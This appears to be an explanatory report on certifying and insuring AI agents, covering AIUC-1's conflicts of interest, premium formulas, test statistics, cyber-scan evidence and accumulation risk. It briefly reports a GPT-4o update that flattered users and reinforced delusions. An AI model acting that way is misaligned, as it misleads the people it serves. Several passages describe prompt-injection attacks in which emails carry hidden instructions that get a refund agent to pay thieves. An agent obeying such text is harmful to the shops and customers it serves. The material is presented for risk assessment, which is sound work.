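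Zeltser's second question is about the auditor, which the vendor chooses and pays. Auditors compete for repeat business, and he says promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, a common audit of how service companies protect data. An auditor that asks for six months of refund logs may lose the job to one that accepts a screenshot. The pressure to be lenient may increase as AIUC accredits more auditors.

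AIUC could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation, which gives auditors some reason to be thorough. But the same power makes it awkward for an auditor to criticize AIUC's tests, and AIUC-1 has no outside body to settle such a disagreement. Zeltser contrasts AIUC-1 with SOC 2, which the professional body for American accountants governs, and with ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within a company, which relies on accredited certification bodies.

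Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some safety and society requirements. This fits the society domain in the July version, which requires companies to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse. It fits the safety domain less well, since that domain includes three kinds of outside test.

### One company in most of the roles

Zeltser reports a broader objection from the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

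| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with outside contributors |
| Accrediting auditors | AIUC |
| Helping the vendor fix gaps | AIUC |
| Testing the agent | AIUC |
| Auditing the controls | An accredited auditor chosen by the vendor |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Selecting and pricing risks | AIUC, according to Mindgard |
| Paying claims | A licensed insurer |

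Each of AIUC's roles gives it a reason to be lenient in another. If its standard were stricter, fewer companies could buy a certificate. If AIUC fails an agent, it delays the certificate and the sale of insurance, and it may also be criticizing repairs its own staff recommended. An underwriter at AIUC who distrusts a test result has to challenge a colleague.

Zeltser compares this with credit ratings. Bond issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors relied on the ratings and bore the losses. In AIUC's case, the vendor pays for the assessment, while its customers and an insurer rely on the result.

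The comparison with bond ratings isn't exact. A bond issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, but only AIUC issues AIUC-1 certificates, so a vendor can't look for an easier tester within the scheme. AIUC also sees the results of every test it runs, so a vendor can't show it only the best one. The insurer may not see the failed tests, however, and AIUC has less reason than the insurer to want them disclosed.

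AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business corrects the incentive, because AIUC would lose money when agents it certified caused losses. If it certified a refund agent that then paid thieves, the claims would reduce its income. Rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated. The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears.

### How AIUC earns money from the insurance

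Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurer. Like Armilla, it works as a managing general agent, so another company pays the claims. AIUC keeps a commission on the premiums. Mindgard says AIUC may also receive a contingent commission, which is larger when the policies produce fewer losses.

Why You Should Join supports part of this account, saying that a partner insurer issues the policies and that AIUC earns money when companies pay for audits or insurance. AIUC's statement of interest to the Financial Stability Board discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance but does not mention insurance, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the commission. Mindgard's description of the commission therefore remains secondhand.

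As an example with invented terms, suppose AIUC's certified customers pay $10 million in premiums. AIUC receives 20% of that as a fixed commission, and the insurer has $1 million in other expenses. AIUC also receives 20% of any profit left after claims, the fixed commission and those expenses.

| Claims | AIUC's fixed commission | AIUC's profit commission | Insurer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $2 million | $0.6 million | $2.4 million profit |
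| $7 million | $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| $15 million | $2 million | $0 | $8 million loss |

When claims rise from $4 million to $7 million, AIUC loses $600,000, so its founders are right that losses would hurt it. But when claims rise by another $8 million, to $15 million, AIUC loses nothing more that year, and the insurer bears all of the increase. The profit commission therefore protects the insurer least against rare, very large losses, which should be its main concern.

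AIUC could gain even by certifying an agent that it expects will lose the insurer money. For example, one more vendor might pay a $100,000 premium and cause $150,000 in claims on average, with $10,000 in expenses. As long as the whole program remained profitable, AIUC would gain $20,000 in fixed commission and lose $16,000 in profit commission. Its net gain would be $4,000, before counting what the vendor paid for certification, and the insurer would lose $64,000.

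A larger profit commission, or one that carried losses forward into later years, would make AIUC more careful. AIUC might also have agreed to pay part of the claims, though Mindgard describes no such agreement. The best argument for AIUC's reply is probably that weak tests would put its future income at risk. An insurer that lost $8 million could end the partnership, and AIUC would struggle to find another. That is a serious threat to a young company, but it only takes effect once claims arrive, and AIUC could issue certificates for several years before anyone knew whether its tests had been too easy.

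Mike Kim, who runs the AI governance consultancy Mycroft.io, told Mindgard that "the certifier and the insurer are the same entity". By Mindgard's own account, another company pays the claims, so this isn't quite right. If AIUC paid the claims itself, its reply would be stronger, because it would lose its own money on every bad certificate.

The auditors have even weaker incentives. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, an article on a careers site, says the insurance gives the auditor "real skin in the game too". Schellman says its work includes collecting evidence and writing reports, but does not mention a share in the insurance. A large claim might damage an auditor's reputation, but auditors take that kind of risk in any audit.

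### Whose capital is at risk

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes a similar arrangement for developers of the most advanced models. Under several American proposals, governments would license private organizations to verify developers' safety, but the developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. The article recommends compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers could lose their own money if they misjudged the risk.

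The reasoning is that an insurer gains directly from preventing losses on policies it has sold. LawAI, a legal research institute, cites safety training and devices that monitor driving as examples from car insurance. It adds that insurers have limited capital, and that very volatile losses force them to hold more of it in reserve. An insurer that assessed the refund agent too generously would pay for the mistake from its own funds.

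*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, a Transformer article that AIUC's founders co-wrote, makes a related argument. It cites a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build with brick and prevent fires. But that insurer was a mutual, so the company that set the rules also paid for fires, and its policyholders shared the cost. According to Mindgard's description, most of the cost of a bad AIUC certificate would fall on a different company from the one that sets the rules.

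AIUC's arrangement therefore only partly meets the AI Frontiers standard. An insurer puts capital behind the policies, so it has good reason to examine AIUC's tests before accepting the risk. But the company that makes the assessment has much less at stake than the insurer. Certification and insurance are also separate purchases, according to Mindgard, so a vendor can hold a certificate without a policy. In that case no insurer has risked anything on the result, and the shop may not know that unless it asks to see the policy.

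The insurer could reduce the conflict without breaking up AIUC's business by having another company retest a random sample of certified agents and requiring AIUC to pay a fixed share of every claim. If AIUC paid 20% of claims in the example above, the vendor that now earns it $4,000 would cost it at least $10,000 before certification fees, even with no profit commission. AIUC's submission also gives a reason for outside retests, warning that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence". Having a single company test every certified agent is an obvious example of such reliance.

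## Pricing from test results, and whether scan scores predict claims

Car insurers set premiums mostly from past claims, but few claims about AI agents exist yet, and Trout and colleagues expect claims records to go out of date quickly because the technology changes fast. They want insurers to price from tests of the agent instead, and Trout's employer sells such tests. Their proposal depends on test results predicting losses, and nearly all the evidence on that comes from scans of companies' ordinary computer systems.

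### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation risk) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Multiplying the first three factors gives the expected loss, the average amount the insurer would pay in a year. The next three adjust that amount, and the division adds the insurer's margin. The formula comes without values, so the values below are invented. They describe a large retailer whose agent works like the shop's refund agent but has a million conversations a year.

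| Factor | What it measures | Invented value | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of one loss | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Probability | Losses per conversation | 2 in a million | $0.08 per conversation |
| Exposure | Conversations a year | 1 million | $80,000 |
| System specifications | Safeguards and other features of the agent | 0.8 | $64,000 |
| Sector | Risk of the industry | 1.25 | $80,000 |
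| Accumulation risk | Chance that many customers have losses at once | 1.1 | $88,000 |
| Profit margin | Share of the premium the insurer keeps | 20% | $110,000 |

An insurer can estimate severity from records of AI incidents and from the cost of similar incidents without AI. A leaked customer list costs much the same whether an agent or an employee leaked it. Red teaming adds an estimate of the worst case, such as the most sensitive record a tester could extract. But the formula uses the average severity, which the worst case may far exceed, so red teaming is more useful for setting the policy's limit.

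Trout and colleagues would estimate probability from performance evaluations of ordinary use. Insurers usually measure exposure by revenue or company size, both of which are crude. A second retailer with the same revenue might let its agent handle only 10,000 conversations a year. Both retailers would pay $110,000 if insurers priced on revenue, but the second would pay $1,100 if they priced on use. Model suppliers could report this use to insurers, much as devices in cars report driving.

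The factor of 0.8 for safeguards cuts the retailer's premium by $27,500. Trout and colleagues cite precedents for discounts of this size, including discounts of up to 25% from cyber insurers for excellent security and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance based on engineers' reports. But an insurer could easily count the same safeguard twice. If the agent had a refund cap during the tests, the cap has already lowered the measured probability, and a further discount for it would make the premium too low.

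The sector factor accounts for the same mistake costing more in some industries. An agent at a bank can set off regulatory action and market losses that an agent managing a retailer's inventory cannot. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's expenses. If commissions and claims handling took another 25% of the premium, the insurer would have to divide $88,000 by 0.55 instead of 0.8, and the retailer would pay $160,000.

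Insurers have priced new technology with little claims data before. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers were rating accidents "with remarkable accuracy" by the 1970s, partly because they employed engineers and inspected the plants. That is encouraging, but reactors were few enough to inspect closely, and outsiders couldn't test them for weaknesses by email, as they can with some AI agents.

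### Clean tests and rare losses

Tests of ordinary size are far too small to measure the probability in this example. An agent that passes 100 independent probes without a failure could still fail about 3% of the time. That is the 95% upper bound, meaning the failure rate p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 2.95%.

In the example, the retailer's agent causes a loss in 0.0002% of conversations, so the bound is about 15,000 times that frequency. More tests lower the bound slowly.

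| Probes, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 1.5 million | 0.0002% | About 2 |

Many failures cost nothing, so these bounds aren't forecasts of losses. The clean run of 100 probes also doesn't rule out very large losses. An agent that caused a $40,000 loss in 0.2% of conversations would have an 82% chance of passing all 100 probes, but over a million conversations a year it would cost $80 million.

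Running 1.5 million probes at five cents each would cost $75,000, more than two thirds of the premium. Even then, an agent with a failure rate of two per million conversations would have a 95% chance of failing at least once during the test, so only a much safer agent would be likely to finish without a failure.

Testers can learn more from each conversation by choosing difficult ones. If each probe were 1,000 times as likely to cause a failure as an ordinary conversation, 1,500 probes without a failure would be as informative as 1.5 million ordinary conversations without one. Engineers do the same when they test a part under extra heat or strain to learn how long it will last. For an agent, however, nobody knows whether the multiplier is 10 or 10,000, and it would differ between scanners.

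Tests measure frequent failures much better than rare ones. If an agent makes a wrong refund in 2% of ordinary conversations, 1,000 simulated conversations should show about 20 wrong refunds, which is enough for a usable estimate. But frequent losses tend to be small, and the customer usually pays the first part of each loss, so the insurer mostly pays for the rare, large losses that tests measure worst.

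Tests can also rank agents. If 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed against one agent and 60 of the same 1,000 succeed against another, the second is weaker against those attacks, and an insurer could reasonably charge more for it. The results don't show whether the surcharge should be 10% or 200%, because that depends on how much claim costs rise with the share of attacks that succeed.

### From attack success to a year's losses

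An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that succeed, but a premium has to cover losses from a year of real incidents. To set a premium, the insurer also needs to know how often attackers try, how often someone stops them in time, and how much harm each successful attack does.

In the shop's scan, 12 of 200 attacks succeeded, but only two of them, or 1% of all attempts, produced a refund. Suppose 500 hostile emails arrive in a year and produce refunds at the same rate. The agent approves five refunds of $40, a clerk stops two of them, and the shop loses $120. If 50,000 hostile emails arrive and everything else stays the same, the shop loses $12,000, even though the scan report would be identical.

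The success rate and the number of attacks also affect each other. Thieves tend to return to a shop where they have succeeded, so halving the success rate might reduce losses by more than half. But a burst of strange refunds could make the clerk more careful. An insurer that multiplies the scan's success rate by an assumed number of attacks will miss both effects.

Claims rates and attack success rates can look similar, but they are not directly comparable because a claims rate covers a company's claims over a whole year and a success rate covers single attempts. According to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), the cyber insurer Coalition had a claims rate of 1.54% in 2025 and an average loss of $116,000, or about $1,800 per policy. A scan in which 1.54% of attacks succeeded would not show whether the agent's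 owner was an average risk.

### Outside-in scans and cyber claims

No published study appears to have compared scans of AI agents with later insurance claims. The closest evidence comes from scans of companies' public systems, run from outside their networks. Several security ratings companies turn these scans into scores, and brokers have compared the scores with their clients' claims.

One of the main studies is *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, by Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh. Bitsight supplied ratings for 365,000 organizations, but the analysis covers only the roughly 12,000 that had bought cyber insurance through Marsh McLennan. The study defines an incident as a malicious attack that led to a claim or a notice to the insurer. The data cover almost 16,000 company-years between 2018 and 2021,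 with an incident rate of 2.35%, so the results depend on about 375 incidents.

The analysts took each company's rating at the start of the year and counted incidents afterward, as a test of prediction requires. Compared with companies rated 750 or higher, those rated from 300 to 500 were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident, and those rated from 700 to 750 were 1.1 times as likely. How quickly companies fixed known software flaws correlated most strongly with incidents, and the overall rating ranked fifth.

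A ratio of 4.8 is useful for sorting thousands of applicants but much less useful for judging one. If 1.5% of the best-rated companies had an incident each year, about 7% of the worst-rated would, and the other 93% would have none.

SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* describes a similar study with Marsh McLennan. The study also covered about 12,000 organizations, from 2019 to 2021, and had an incident rate of 3.1%, counting accidents as well as attacks. Seven measures had predictive power, led by the security of laptops, phones and other devices. SecurityScorecard's total score, which an underwriter in a hurry is most likely to look at, was not among the seven.

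In the same study, only 1.6% of companies with revenue under $100 million had an incident, compared with 9.9% of those above $1 billion. This sixfold difference is larger than the one between Bitsight's best and worst ratings. Large companies have more computers for a scanner to find fault with and for criminals to attack, so a bad score may partly measure size. The Bitsight study describes no adjustment for size. SecurityScorecard analyzed four size groups separately and found a leading factor in three, but only statistical noise in the fourth, companies with revenue between $500 million and $1 billion.

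Neither study appears to disclose who paid for it, and Marsh McLennan had business ties to the ratings company in both. It had already agreed to use Bitsight's ratings in its work for clients, according to Bitsight's announcement of the partnership, and SecurityScorecard (2022) announced a similar collaboration. SecurityScorecard's staff were also on its study's project team. In both cases, Marsh McLennan did not share its claims data with the ratings company, so neither company could select incidents that favored its ratings.

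Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, used machine learning to test how well scan data predicts claims. Its first study found that revenue predicted claims better than any other single factor, according to its later report *Scanning the Horizon* (2024). Only a small percentage of the scan data improved the predictions, according to slides by Gallagher (2022). An insurer that buys a scanner with hundreds of checks may therefore get most of the benefit from a few of them.

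The broker's later study used Bitsight data on 62,000 organizations in 67 countries. It compared companies' security when they bought insurance with their later claims, according to Pocock and Poynter's *How broadening our use of cybersecurity data can help insurers*. Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024) reports that the fifth of companies with the weakest security were almost seven times as likely to claim as the fifth with the strongest.

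Bitsight (2024) emphasizes another result, that insurers could lower their loss ratio by up to 16.4% by removing the most damaging 20% of risks. A loss ratio is claims and related costs divided by premiums. If the removed companies paid a fifth of the premiums and the 16.4% is a relative reduction, they caused about a third of the losses:

1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.164) ≈ 33%.

That would be worth a lot to an insurer. But two thirds of the losses would still come from companies the model accepted, and the model used other facts, such as company size, in addition to scans.

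| Study | Organizations | Difference in risk | Connection with the scanning company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh McLennan, with Bitsight | About 12,000 | 4.8 times, lowest against highest rating band | Commercial partners |
| SecurityScorecard, with Marsh McLennan | About 12,000 | Seven factors correlated with incidents | Commercial partners, joint project team |
| Pocock and Poynter, for Gallagher Re | 62,000 | Almost 7 times, weakest against strongest fifth | Bitsight supplied the data |

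### What insurers and academics have found

Cyber insurers can compare scan results with their own claims, and they often find large differences in claim rates for particular products. Seymour and Woods (2024) reviewed such findings for American insurance regulators in *Effectiveness of Security Controls*. Seymour worked for the insurer Coalition and Woods for the University of Edinburgh, though Woods has since joined Coalition as a researcher. Coalition's policyholders with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to claim, and those with a certain Cisco firewall device visible from the internet were 4.7 times as likely to claim.

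TechTarget reports that the claims rate for the Cisco devices was around 2.5 times that of similar devices in 2021 and 2022, then rose to nearly five times in 2023. The comparison groups may have differed, but criminals also began exploiting the devices more heavily. A scanner would have reported the same device in all three years, even though the relative risk to an insurer roughly doubled.

The review also gives a reason for caution about setting prices from test results. Meyer and colleagues found that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, reduced break-ins by 98.56% on accounts whose passwords had leaked. Yet when Marsh compared 11 security measures with claims in 2023, multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction. Seymour and Woods suggest that it protects single accounts very well but is much less effective across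 an organization, where its setup varies. A defense that stops 98% of injections in a test of the refund agent might likewise reduce the shop's total losses by much less.

Seymour and Woods identify three limits on the scan studies:

- The studies show correlation. A company that fixes flaws quickly probably does other things well, so making a careless company fix its flaws faster might help less than the figures suggest.
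- Scanners measure what is easy to see from outside. For example, Marsh McLennan found in 2025 that companies which rehearse their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious one, and no outside-in scan can see a rehearsal.
- Insurers act on what they learn. Once an insurer refuses applicants with a dangerous device, or makes them replace it, the device stops producing claims and may look harmless in the next study.

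There is less independent academic research, and it usually measures something other than claims. Seymour and Woods report that Nagle and colleagues (2017) found more signs of compromise at large American companies with more open network ports. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues found that the number of addresses and domains a hosting company manages explained 71% of the variation in abuse on its network, which is another effect of size. In 2021, Woods and Böhme reviewed the academic literature on which security measures reduce harm and concluded that "actionable answers are unavailable based on current evidence." The insurance studies have provided better evidence, but most come from companies with something to sell.

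Coalition's behavior is also evidence that scans predict claims. In June 2026 it stopped requiring small Australian businesses to answer questions about their security before getting a quote. In *Why We Made Security Control Questions Optional for Australian SMEs*, Coalition says its scan data correlates "far more accurately" with losses than an ordinary application. It gives no figures. Coalition may also have made the change because a shorter form wins customers, but it would lose money if it relied on scans that didn't predict losses.

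These studies apply to the refund agent only by analogy. They show that a cheap automated check can help predict claims and that some checks do so much better than others, but not that a prompt injection score would help. Marsh McLennan compared Bitsight's ratings with incidents at thousands of insured companies over several years, and nobody has published a similar comparison for agents.

Such a study would need many agents. Suppose agents had claims at Coalition's overall rate of 1.54%, and the half with worse scan scores had twice as many claims as the half with better scores. If an insurer covered 1,000 agents for a year, it would expect about five claims in the better half and ten in the worse half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would need to cover about 4,500 agents for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard.

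### Coalition's chatbot claims

Coalition has published some claims data on chatbots, the closest match to the refund agent in any insurer's public figures. Its 2025 report on web privacy drew on nearly 200 claims from 2023 to 2025 and scans of 5,000 business websites. Andrews reports in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that chatbots appeared in 5% of the web privacy claims. About 77% of the nearly 200 claims involved websites, according to Help Net Security's *Old privacy laws create new risks for businesses*, so chatbots probably appeared in seven or eight.

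In all of these claims, customers relied on an old Florida wiretapping law and complained that the chatbot hadn't told them it was recording the conversation. None of the claims was about an agent being hacked or giving a wrong answer. Hundreds of prompt injections would not have revealed the missing disclosure, which someone could have noticed in a few seconds by reading the chatbot's opening message.

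The 5% figure doesn't show whether chatbots are risky either, because that depends on how many of Coalition's customers have them. If 5% did, those customers would be no more likely than others to face a claim, and if 50% did, they would be much less likely. The website scans could help answer this, but the published summaries don't compare claims rates for sites with and without chatbots. They do report that only 19% of the sites had a banner asking for consent to data collection. The scans came from businesses applying for insurance, and *Debunking 4 Myths Around Wrongful Collection* (Woods, 2025) includes a disclaimer that the findings may not be representative. Coalition released the report on the same day as a privacy product, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

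Claim frequency can change quickly even when websites stay the same. Coalition's sequel, *Understanding Why Privacy Claims Doubled in H1 2026* (2026), reports that the frequency of privacy claims doubled in the first half of the year. One man who files complaints without a lawyer did not appear in the 2025 data, but by mid-2026 he was sending more demand letters than all the law firms combined. In July a judge restricted his ability to sue in one federal district. A website with the same tracking tools in 2025 and 2026 would have had the same scan result both times, but a very different chance of a claim. Someone who found a profitable way to trick refund agents could cause a similar jump in agent insurance claims.

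### Loss ratios among large cyber insurers

Trout and colleagues argue more broadly that careful underwriting and continued scanning reduce losses. They compare the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in American regulators' data from 2018 to 2024, sorting them by loss ratio each year. The best quartile's loss ratio averages 29% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They take this as a sign that disciplined insurers had fewer and smaller claims.

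However, sorting the insurers by their loss ratios guarantees a gap between the best and the worst. If all 20 were equally good and luck alone gave their loss ratios a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, the best five would still average about 53 points below the worst five. In a year of heavier and less predictable losses, the standard deviation might rise to 30 points and the gap to 73. Luck could therefore produce gaps like those of 2019 and 2020, although this doesn't prove that it did. A better test would be to check how the five best insurers in one year did in the next.

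An insurer can also improve its loss ratio without reducing its customers' losses. If it pays $60 in claims for every $100 in premiums, it can lower the ratio from 60% to 40% by raising the price to $150, even if claims stay the same. It can also turn away risky customers, who will then have the same losses without insurance or with a competitor.

Trout and colleagues think pricing explains only part of the gap. They note that Beazley and Corvus, which combine insurance with security services, report low loss ratios. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% for the whole economy. The survey is better evidence because it concerns losses directly. But companies that buy cyber insurance may be more careful to begin with, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of scanning from the effects of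 everything else insurers do.

Coalition advertises that its customers have 73% fewer claims than the industry average. Some of that may come from its scans and alerts, but Coalition also chooses whom to insure, and small companies have fewer incidents than large ones. Coalition also says that 80% of customers who made a claim had never activated their account on its security platform. That would link activation to fewer claims only if customers who didn't make a claim were more likely to have activated theirs.

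Trout and colleagues note that scholars are generally skeptical that cyber insurance improves security. One reason, particular to insurance against crime, is that criminals may prefer victims whose insurers can pay a ransom. Insurance could therefore make attacks more profitable even while insurers help their customers defend themselves.

An insurer could get much better evidence by offering free scans and help with repairs to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves' claims. This would separate the effect of scanning from existing differences between companies that choose it and those that don't. It would also show whether a discount for scanning is worth its cost, which correlation alone can't show.

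### When one cause produces many losses

The calculations so far treat each policyholder's losses separately. Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once, and a scan of one agent can't measure it.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of a $40,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year, costing $400,000, and the chance of more than 20 is well under 1%. Now suppose all the shops' agents run on the same model, and the only risk is a flaw in that model, which has a 1% chance of appearing each year and would cause a loss at every shop. The expected cost is still $400,000 a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $40 million in a year when the flaw appears. Each shop's own risk is 1% in both cases, so even a perfect scan of each agent would give the same result.

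The second case exaggerates a real dependence. Trout and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. A change at one of these companies can reach many agents immediately. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update about a week later because the model had begun flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. A refund agent that became too agreeable might start granting refunds to anyone who insisted.

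Losses can also spread through other shared parts. Researchers found a flaw that affected all agents built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have leaked customers' records. Three companies provide about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A court ruling that made companies liable for more of what their agents say would raise the cost of past and future mistakes without any technical failure.

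Several things reduce the danger. The model companies each offer several families of models, which fail in different ways, and Trout and colleagues say most developers keep a backup from another provider. Developers also replace software so often that a hidden flaw has less time to spread. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could hit many agents at once, but none has caused a major loss yet. However, if one provider failed and thousands of shops switched to the same backup at once, the insurer would have a new concentration of risk, possibly on a model that none of the shops' scans had tested.

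Cyber insurers already see many claims that share a cause. At-Bay (2026) found that one kind of ransomware, Akira, was behind more than 40% of its ransomware claims in 2025. Many of the companies that made those claims faced the same attackers using the same methods, so their losses were not all independent.

Insurers currently limit accumulation risk with low policy limits and exclusions, such as those for widespread outages at a model provider. An exclusion for flaws in the model itself would be harder to apply. If a shop's agent issued a wrongful refund, for example, the insurer would have to decide whether the model or the shop's setup was at fault. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the model without the shop's software. This is possible only if the shop kept good records.

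The formula also accounts for accumulation risk through its loading of 1.1. In the retailer's example, the loading adds $8,000 to the expected cost before the insurer's margin. An insurer with 1,000 such policies would collect $8 million a year from it. If each policy had a limit of $1 million and a shared flaw exhausted all of them, the insurer would owe $1 billion. The loading would cover that if it happened no more than once in 125 years, but nobody has the data to tell whether it would be that rare. The insurer would also need to have the $1 billion, or a reinsurer that has it, in the year the flaw appears.

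To set the loading sensibly, an insurer has to count how many of its customers depend on the same suppliers. Cyber insurers have begun to do this for older technology. *Gallagher Re's Scanning the Horizon*, from Bitsight, describes data on companies' shared dependence on services such as Amazon's cloud. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks the equivalent for agents, such as the share that use the same model provider or data sources. Full scan reports could help because each should name the agent's model, so an insurer with 1,000 reports could count how many agents use each model.

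## When a scan is out of date or wrong

A scan describes the refund agent on the day of the test, but the insurer pays for losses over the following year. Suppose the shop scans the agent in December and buys a policy that runs from 1 January to 31 December. If the agent gives money away in October, it may by then have a different model, different instructions and more tools than when it was scanned. The scan report may also have been wrong in December, in which case the shop, the insurer and the scanning company may argue about who should pay.

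### How the agent changes in one year

| Date | Change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | The shop moves the agent to a new version of the model | Repeat the full scan before the switch |
| 22 March | A manager rewrites the instructions to be more generous to unhappy customers | Repeat the tests for false promises and wrongful refunds |
| 3 May | The payment company adds a tool for new charges to its MCP server | Block the tool, or test it before the agent can use it |
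| 14 June | The shop lets the agent refund up to $1,000 without a clerk, instead of $200 | Check that the new limit works, and tell the insurer |
| 8 August | Researchers publish a new way to hide instructions in an email | Test the new attack |
| 20 October | The shop corrects the phone number in the agent's email signature | Nothing |

The February change matters most because the agent's response to every attack depends on the model. Claude Fable 5.1's results against an adaptive attacker showed that a newer model isn't always safer.

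The June change would not affect the attack success rate, but it would let an attacker take five times as much per email. Nothing would change at the shop in August, so a rule to retest after every update would miss the new attack. The shop may also not know about some changes, because a model provider can update a model without changing its name.

A small retest can miss a real change. In the December scan, 6% of attacks succeeded. If the new instructions doubled that to 12%, a retest with 50 independent attacks would still have a 13% chance of showing 6% or less.

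### Yearly, quarterly and weekly tests

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers need regular tests because models and attack methods change from month to month. They suggest repeating the technical tests about every quarter with the latest methods, as AIUC-1 requires, and doing a full audit every year.

If a weakness appears at a random time and every test catches it, it goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests on average. If each test catches it with probability d, and the interval is T, the average wait is

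T/2 + T × (1 − d)/d.

| Frequency | Average wait if every test catches the weakness | Average wait if each test has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 183 days | 548 days |
| Quarterly | 46 days | 137 days |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |

The last column is calculated as if each test were a fresh chance to find the weakness. A scanner that repeats the same 200 attacks will probably miss a weakness in December that it missed in January. Four scans that each use new attacks could therefore be more useful than 52 identical ones.

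A company could pass a penetration test in January, suffer a breach in March and still have an insurer judge it on the January result. Mitchell Spicer made this point to Hinton (2026) in *A Pen Test Is A Snapshot*. He co-founded Revelion, a London company that sells penetration tests run by AI, and Revelion uses the same argument to sell its service of 52 tests a year.

Hinton supports Spicer's starting point with figures from the security company Mandiant. In 2018 and 2019, attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw after its patch came out. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 they typically exploited a flaw seven days before its patch came out. These figures are a good argument against relying on a yearly test, but a weaker one for weekly tests, because a tester may not know about a flaw that the software's maker hasn't patched yet. The figures also concern ordinary software, and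 nobody can patch the refund agent's tendency to obey strangers the way they would patch a software flaw.

The payment card industry requires penetration tests at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. A similar rule would suit the refund agent, with quarterly scans in place of the yearly test, but scanning after a change depends on somebody noticing it. Andrew Horkan, whose company Cyber Tzar sells security scores, described a defense supplier with four security certifications that had more than 17,000 open ports after a server move in June. Frequent automated checks are most useful for changes like this, which nobody thinks to report.

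Scan results are less useful to a company that can't act on them. Horkan also described a client that spent £25,000 on a penetration test and had no money left to fix the problems the test found.

### Measuring the time to fix

Escape proposes measuring the average time a company takes to fix only those weaknesses proven exploitable. Yacine Souam of Escape told Hinton that timing the repair of everything a scanner flags "mostly measures noise". Including false alarms can make a company look faster at repairs than it is. If it dismisses 90 false alarms in a day each and takes 60 days to fix each of ten real flaws, its average across all 100 findings is 6.9 days.

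The clock should stop when a retest shows that the fix works, and retesting an agent takes more than one attempt. The hidden instruction that redirected refunds worked in three of 50 emails. If the fix had done nothing, there would still be about a 5% chance of the instruction failing in all of another 50 emails, so 50 failures are reasonable evidence of a repair. A single failure would be almost no evidence, because the instruction already failed in 94% of emails before the fix.

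Souam says the number also needs a statement of how much the company tested. A company that tests only its website might fix every proven flaw in two days and know nothing about flaws in its refund agent. The statement should also include how often the company tests, because Escape's measure counts time only from when someone proves the flaw. A company that tests yearly and repairs in two days leaves a flaw open for about 185 days on average, even if every test catches it. One that tests weekly and repairs in 20 days leaves it open for about 24 days, yet scores ten times worse on Escape's measure.

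Several other companies want insurers to consider repair speed. In April, CyberCube's *Rise of AI Demands New Approach to Cyber Underwriting* (2026) said that attackers were exploiting unpatched systems and badly configured logins more quickly. In November, CyberCube advised insurers to make patch speed a core underwriting question. Bitsight's *After Mythos* argues that the best applicants are those who can fix problems, whatever their first scan shows. It mentions "exposure decay curves" alongside average patch time. A curve showing the share of flaws still open over time would expose a company that fixed the easy ones and ignored the rest.

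Insurers may already be doing this. Zafran's *Cyber Insurers Are Now Underwriting Your Vulnerability Response Speed* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from July that insurers now measure how quickly customers find and patch flaws. All these companies sell security products or risk data, but the basic argument is sound, because attackers have more chances to exploit a flaw that stays open longer.

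For the refund agent, an insurer should also ask how quickly the shop can limit the damage. Making the agent more resistant to hidden instructions could take weeks, but the shop could lower its refund cap to $20 in a few minutes.

### Monitoring the agent during the policy

An insurer that monitors the agent doesn't have to wait for the next test. Mosaic launched an underwriting system called HALO in September 2026, starting with cyber and technology liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses. *A Carrier Built The Thing Vendors Have Been Selling* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Mosaic built the system in-house and keeps it running after a policy starts. An insurer that builds monitoring for its own use has a better reason to believe in it than a company that sells it. Monitoring from outside the shop's network might detect a newly opened port, but it would not detect the agent's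 new instructions.

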